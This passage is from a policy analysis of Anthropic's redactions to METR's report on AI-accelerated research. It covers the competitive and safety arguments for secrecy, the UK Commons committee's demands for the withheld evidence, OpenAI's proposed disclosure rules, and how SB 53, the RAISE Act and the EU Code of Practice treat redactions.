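The safety argument is stronger. If rivals speed up, everyone has less time to develop safeguards, and a careful company has less room to slow down. How much harm this does depends on who is ahead. If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and a leak helps the rival gain a month, the leader still reaches each new capability first and on the same date, so the first dangerous system doesn't arrive any sooner. But the leader can pause for only two months, instead of three, without being overtaken. That matters only if the leader would use the time to pause, or if the smaller gap makes it rush.

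The harm is more direct when the two companies are equally advanced, or when the rival can combine the leaked method with its own secrets and take the lead. The leak then makes the most advanced system arrive sooner.

Only a developer that intends to slow down at some point can use the argument about room to slow down, and Anthropic has some claim to it. White points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and says that the company has begun taking voluntary steps towards its proposed rules.

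The safety argument also applies to things that companies do willingly. When a developer releases a model, rivals can distil it. When Anthropic allowed METR to publish that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, rivals learned that automating research is worthwhile. Anthropic presumably thought both were worth the risk. Someone who accepts those risks can't treat the risk of helping rivals as decisive whenever outsiders ask for evidence. They have to show that the redacted details would help rivals much more than these disclosures do.

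Some methods would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a finished model, because these can be cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public model. A method of this kind should stay secret even if no competitor would profit from it. But a table of chips or success rates would rarely contain one.

Outsiders usually can't tell which motive is behind a decision to withhold something. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives the example of OpenAI hiding the written reasoning of its o1-preview model from users, mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model and secondarily to prevent distillation. The decision would have looked the same from outside if preventing distillation had been the main reason.

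A company's motives for withholding information are easier to separate when the information would embarrass it without helping a rival. Anthropic cancelled METR's check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work. Publishing the result would not have given a competitor a method or sped up the race, so neither concern justifies keeping it from the public.

### What the public loses

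People outside the companies badly underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If people who follow the subject this closely could not see the acceleration in public data, most governments probably couldn't either, and governments can't respond to acceleration they don't know about.

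Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have known, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly that progress was fast. But a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss, and outsiders could reasonably have taken this one for marketing because it came from people at companies that sell AI.

Governments already face decisions that depend on these data. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP assessed their case and found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation will speed up AI progress and what risks that would bring. It still favoured some preparatory action. The redacted evidence bears directly on the size of the speed-up.

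Amodei's own proposals would require some of this evidence too. In the week of White's letter, he published an essay proposing five principles for AI safety legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To enforce that limit, a government would have to measure how fast a company is moving and how much of its speed comes from AI. Anthropic has made public a good deal of the evidence about its speed, but almost none about how much of it comes from AI.

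The public still got METR's conclusions and lost only the ability to check most of them. That loss is small if METR is right, but large if it made a mistake that another analyst would have noticed. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Evaluators also have to argue for each disclosure before anyone knows which facts will matter. The post *total research transparency would be nice* objects to this and describes the science of alignment as barely begun. Under current norms, an evaluator such as METR must explain in advance how each piece of information it wants to publish relates to the risk of losing control of AI, while a company that refuses to disclose something doesn't have to make an equally detailed case. The author thinks complete openness about research would make it far simpler to decide on rules for AI and enforce them.

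Complete openness would also give every rival every method, so its benefits would have to be very large. Buck mentions a similar proposal for radical transparency by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and thinks there isn't the political will for its extreme versions.

Publishing company-wide figures seems right, because rivals gain little from them and the public can use them to check METR's work. Details of particular methods should probably be withheld. Few people outside the AI companies could analyse a breakdown of Anthropic's training gains, and most people with the skills to do so work for its competitors. Whether a small group of trusted readers could do the checking is still an open question.

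### The exchange with Parliament

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has been running an inquiry into AI since September 30. On October 13 it questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to White about the METR report. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the unredacted report or the missing material in some other form, along with the basis for each redaction. The deadline was December 4.

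White replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information because of its sensitivity. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." McCandlish had conceded the same on X.

The reply gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked for the reason for each. A fuller answer would probably have taken little work. Faisal reports that Anthropic received the unredacted report on October 22, two weeks before publication, so somebody there had already decided, passage by passage, what to remove.

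In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it in confidence with a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic had not publicly answered by December 5.

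White's stated reason explains why other developers should not see the material, but it does not cover the second request, since a confidential copy would not go to them. Anthropic has also shown that sharing material more narrowly can work. In this assessment and in METR's March review of sabotage risk (2026), METR read the full text and wrote about it without publishing the secrets.

Anthropic could still argue that secrets would be less safe with Parliament than with METR, because committee members are politicians with no special training in protecting technical information. Sharing the data with a second body also makes it harder to refuse a third. If each body that holds a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it, one more body adds little risk, but ten have an 18% chance of at least one leak. A company that expects legislators to demand whatever it shows an evaluator may also show the evaluator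 less. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could decline any request, so this could happen without anybody noticing.

These are arguments for being careful about how the committee sees the report. The committee could read it under supervision at Anthropic's London office and keep no copy. It could also ask technical experts to read it on its behalf. White mentions in the letter that Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but does not offer to let the institute read the report for the committee. Experts might also be more useful readers than MPs, most of whom could not judge whether METR had interpreted the pre-training metrics correctly.

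House of Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers but little practical ability to force a company to comply. The US Congress has more power to do so. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been available without them. Crediting the idea to the journalist Kelsey Piper, Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

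### OpenAI's call for a common rule

OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, though it also wants to protect proprietary information. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make companies publish this progress and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety commitments. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asked governments to develop common ways of measuring the progress.

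A rule requiring all companies to publish the same figures would weaken the commercial case for secrecy. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back. Under the rule, each would learn about as much as it reveals, and none would fall far behind because of it. The leader would still lose something, since it has more to reveal.

The safety case for withholding the data would not get weaker under a shared disclosure rule, and might get stronger. If every developer published which methods had worked, all of them would speed up together. A shared rule would therefore work well for company-wide figures, which reveal few methods, but poorly for the evidence that Anthropic redacted. OpenAI's exception for proprietary information may be meant to deal with this, but it doesn't specify who would decide what counts as proprietary. If each company decides for itself, they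 could all publish headline numbers and withhold the evidence behind them.

### What the law lets a company remove

Some governments already have rules on redacting safety documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish certain safety documents but lets them redact some passages. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, does something similar. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

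| Rules | What a company may leave out of the public version | Must it explain each redaction? | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Yes, as far as it can without revealing the secret | The company, which must keep it for five years |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Similar, and also information about staff or customers | No | The company, and state officials on request |
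| EU Code of Practice | Sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards | No | The EU's AI Office |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that moved it closer to California's SB 53, so the two laws' redaction rules are probably now much alike.

The European approach deals best with the fourth premise. Companies give the full documents to a regulator whose officials have a legal duty of confidentiality, and the public gets a summary. California requires companies to explain themselves to the public, but no one routinely receives the full text. Large developers must give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But the company writes the summaries, so the state sees the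 productivity data only if the company includes it.

None of these rules required Anthropic to justify its redactions to METR's report, because they apply to documents that developers must produce about their own safety practices and models. METR wrote its assessment under a private agreement. If the standard in SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have had to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, which is close to what Byrne requested on November 27. METR's table of withheld evidence provides much of that description, but the public has only one general reason for the redactions.

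The rules also don't cover evidence that a company leaves out of the document, such as the internal data behind Anthropic's February risk report. METR had seen some of those data through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to omit them.
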